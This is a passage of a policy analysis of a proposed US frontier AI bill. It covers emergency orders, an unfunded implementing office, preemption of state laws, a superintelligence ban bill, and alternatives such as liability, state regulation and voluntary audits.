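The bill addresses many of the complaints about the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic, and its sponsors probably had something like them in mind. Every order would have to describe the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, so officials could not keep changing the terms without amending the order. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show the evidence and prove the case. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.

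The protection is weaker for a short order. Under the bill, a provisional order lasting 18 days, as the June controls did, could block a company's product with no ordinary court review. If the Secretary rescinded it, the public would see the written reasons for rescission, but if the Secretary let it lapse, the public might see nothing. Forty-five days is a long time for a company to go without a judge while its competitors are still selling. But it leaves little time to investigate a new kind of danger, and a judge who suspended the order on the second day could defeat its purpose. The limit seems a fair compromise, and the ban on repeating a provisional order on the same facts stops the Secretary from extending it indefinitely.

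The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would curb the improvised licensing that the Center for American Progress complained about. A president could try to avoid the clause by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners. But the clause covers action taken "in substantial part" because of the risk, so a court could question the official reason if there were evidence that the risk was a substantial part of the real one.

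The clause covers only frontier models, so a president would keep any other existing powers over models below the threshold. The president could therefore improvise a restriction on the cheaper model in the efficiency example, with none of these safeguards.

The bill would give all of this power to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the Under Secretary but need not take the advice. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so its duties would conflict, as the Atomic Energy Commission's did. The president can dismiss the Secretary at will, and nothing in the bill would stop a Secretary from acting faster against a company the president disliked than against one the president favored. Congress could at least use the written findings to compare the two cases.

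### Three deadlines and no budget

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the bill's passage to issue three sets of rules, all after public comment. The rules would cover what safety plans must contain, how verifiers are licensed, and which changes to a model or plan are large enough to trigger new duties. In the same period, the office would have to set up one channel for incident reports and another for confidential reports on risk. American agencies usually need far longer than 180 days to issue a single rule, and this office would start with no staff.

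According to Rep. Obernolte's office, the June draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, about ten times the centre's present budget. The draft also allowed the centre to charge fees to verifiers and large developers, and to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The July bill has none of these clauses. The only fee it allows may not exceed the cost of registering large developers.

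Congress could still fund the office through a separate spending law, and an authorisation like the one in the June draft only gives permission to spend, which Congress often doesn't act on. But a hostile or distracted Congress could leave the office without money by doing nothing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* expects the bill to produce an unprepared and underpowered regulator. The Federal Radio Commission had a similar start, but anyone could hear the interference it had to deal with. A lack of experts would do more harm to an office that has to judge whether a verifier's tests for biological weapons are sound.

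Delay by the Under Secretary would postpone the duty to hire a verifier, but not the duty to publish a safety plan. Large developers would have to publish a plan within a year of the bill's passage, even if the Under Secretary had not finished the rules, because the bill itself lists what a plan must cover. That is a mild version of the defaults that Congress used for hazardous waste. The duty to hire a verifier has no such default and would begin one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client.

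If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 August. If the office met that date and licensed its first verifier at the end of December, the duty would begin at the end of 2028. If the rules were a year late, the duty would begin at the end of 2029, and if the office never licensed a verifier, it would never begin. As with the original section 510(k), the companies would benefit from the regulator's delay and would have no reason to help it move faster.

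### What the states would lose

The sponsors intend the new duties to replace some state laws rather than add to them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the preemption clause, which overrides state law, is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could no longer impose new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, decide what their own agencies buy, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

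Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have suspended state laws for three years, but the July clause has no end date. The three-year limit would have forced Congress to review the federal system before extending the suspension. Under the July version, state action could stay blocked even if the federal office were failing, until Congress passed another law. Developers content with a weak regulator would only need to stop that law from passing.

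The timing makes this worse, because the clause has no delayed start and so would take effect when the bill became law. The federal duty to publish a safety plan would begin a year later, and verification later still. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute that supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Trahan's office.

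The clause also covers more developers than the federal duties that would replace the state laws. It would stop a state from requiring any AI developer to report safety incidents "involving an AI model", with no compute threshold. The developer of the model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore owe no federal incident reports, and no state could require them. A court might read the clause more narrowly, because its heading refers to frontier AI. California could also argue that the phrase "new substantive obligations" does not cover a law in force since January 2026. The sponsors plainly intend it to, but the courts would decide.

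*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objects to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft included whistleblower protections. Under the July bill, an employee could still confidentially report a safety incident, as any member of the public could. But the reporting channel does not cover rule violations that are not incidents, and the bill would not protect the employee from dismissal. These gaps matter for a regulator that depends on what companies choose to show it, as the FAA did with Boeing.

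In exchange, state attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers for violating the federal law, as long as the federal government had not already sued. This power to sue resembles the citizen suits that forced the EPA to update its lead standard, but it is weaker because states could use it only against developers, not against a slow regulator. Nobody would have an express right to sue if the Under Secretary missed the 180-day deadlines, so a developer's critics would have to rely on the general law against unreasonable delay.

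### A ban, and the companies' own plans

Some legislators want to ban the most powerful AI rather than supervise it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, which opposes the bill, argues that it would make today's AI illegal.

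A fixed ban can help a regulator, as Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research probably did. Days are easy to count, but no clear marker separates a superintelligent system from a merely very capable one, so the bill has to rely on its list of traits. A list that is too broad will prohibit useful software, and developers will design around one that is too narrow. Congress could then be stuck with a bad list for years, as it was with the Davis Amendment's radio quotas. Someone who thinks one mistake with superintelligence could be irreversible might still accept that risk for the sake of a precise list.

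Among the leading developers, Anthropic wants an agency that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body, and Google has put forward a version of it. OpenAI favours a federal framework.

A law that let an agency block releases would differ from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who benefits from delay. If a developer must wait for permission, a slow agency hurts the company. The company then has reason to supply good data, but also to press for deadlines like those that seem to have made some of the FDA's drug reviews worse. If the agency can only object within a fixed time, a shortage of reviewers lets models through. The agency needs adequate staff in either case, so the FRONTIER Act's empty resources clause would be even more damaging in a law that included a blocking power.

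An industry-funded body would need two safeguards that FINRA has. Developers must be unable to choose a more lenient regulator, and a government supervisor must be able to write rules itself when the body is slow. The body could hire experts at industry salaries, which would solve a hiring problem that the FRONTIER Act does not address. But those experts would also expect to return to the companies they had been judging.

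Each company has an interest in the design it recommends, because a large developer can afford procedures that a small one cannot. That is not evidence of bad faith. The companies that helped write the 1976 device law also favoured themselves, but the law was still better than having no review.

### The case against a new regulator

A serious objection to all these plans is that the United States already has regulators who understand particular dangers. The FDA reviews AI in medical devices, the FAA certifies aircraft software, and the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair uses. These agencies know much more than a new AI office would about what a failure looks like in a hospital or a cockpit, so they have the advantage wherever the harm depends on how someone uses a model. But they have little authority over a general model before anyone has decided what to use it for, and almost none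 over one that stays inside a laboratory.

Liability is another alternative. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that lawsuits work better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than the government does, because a company that must pay for the damage will look for the cheapest precautions. Frontier developers fit that condition well. Rep. Trahan's office's *Latest News* describes a second Trahan bill, the draft CLAIM Act, which would make developers responsible when their AI agents do something that would be unlawful for a person. An open-ended rule like this can cover new conduct without a new statute or an expert agency.

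Shavell also identified when liability fails, and two of his conditions apply here. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, and the company may be unable to pay. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. It would refuse to pay $2 billion for a safeguard that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers would sell large enough policies. Liability therefore works well for the many ordinary harms of AI agents but poorly for the catastrophes in the FRONTIER Act. The two bills could work together, particularly as the preemption clause leaves general state laws in place.

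A third argument is for leaving the work to the states. Several regulators can try different rules, and a state's mistake does less damage than a federal one. Developers complain about having to follow several laws, though those of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that one set of procedures could satisfy much of all three. States have less access to classified information about weapons, and none of them could stop a model everywhere. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act would replace a New York office that has its own income with a federal office that has no money. If the federal office did little, the public would be worse off than under the state laws.

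Private arrangements can also move faster than any of these. Six companies have promised to engage outside auditors by the end of December 2026, about two years before the FRONTIER Act could require a licensed verifier even on a fairly optimistic timetable. Auditors who start now will learn which tests are useful, and a later regulator could adopt them. Waiting for that experience is a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma if mistakes in the meantime are small. But a voluntary system depends on each company still taking part when an audit becomes expensive. NERC's voluntary guidance on cold weather, for example, did not prevent the Texas blackouts of 2021.
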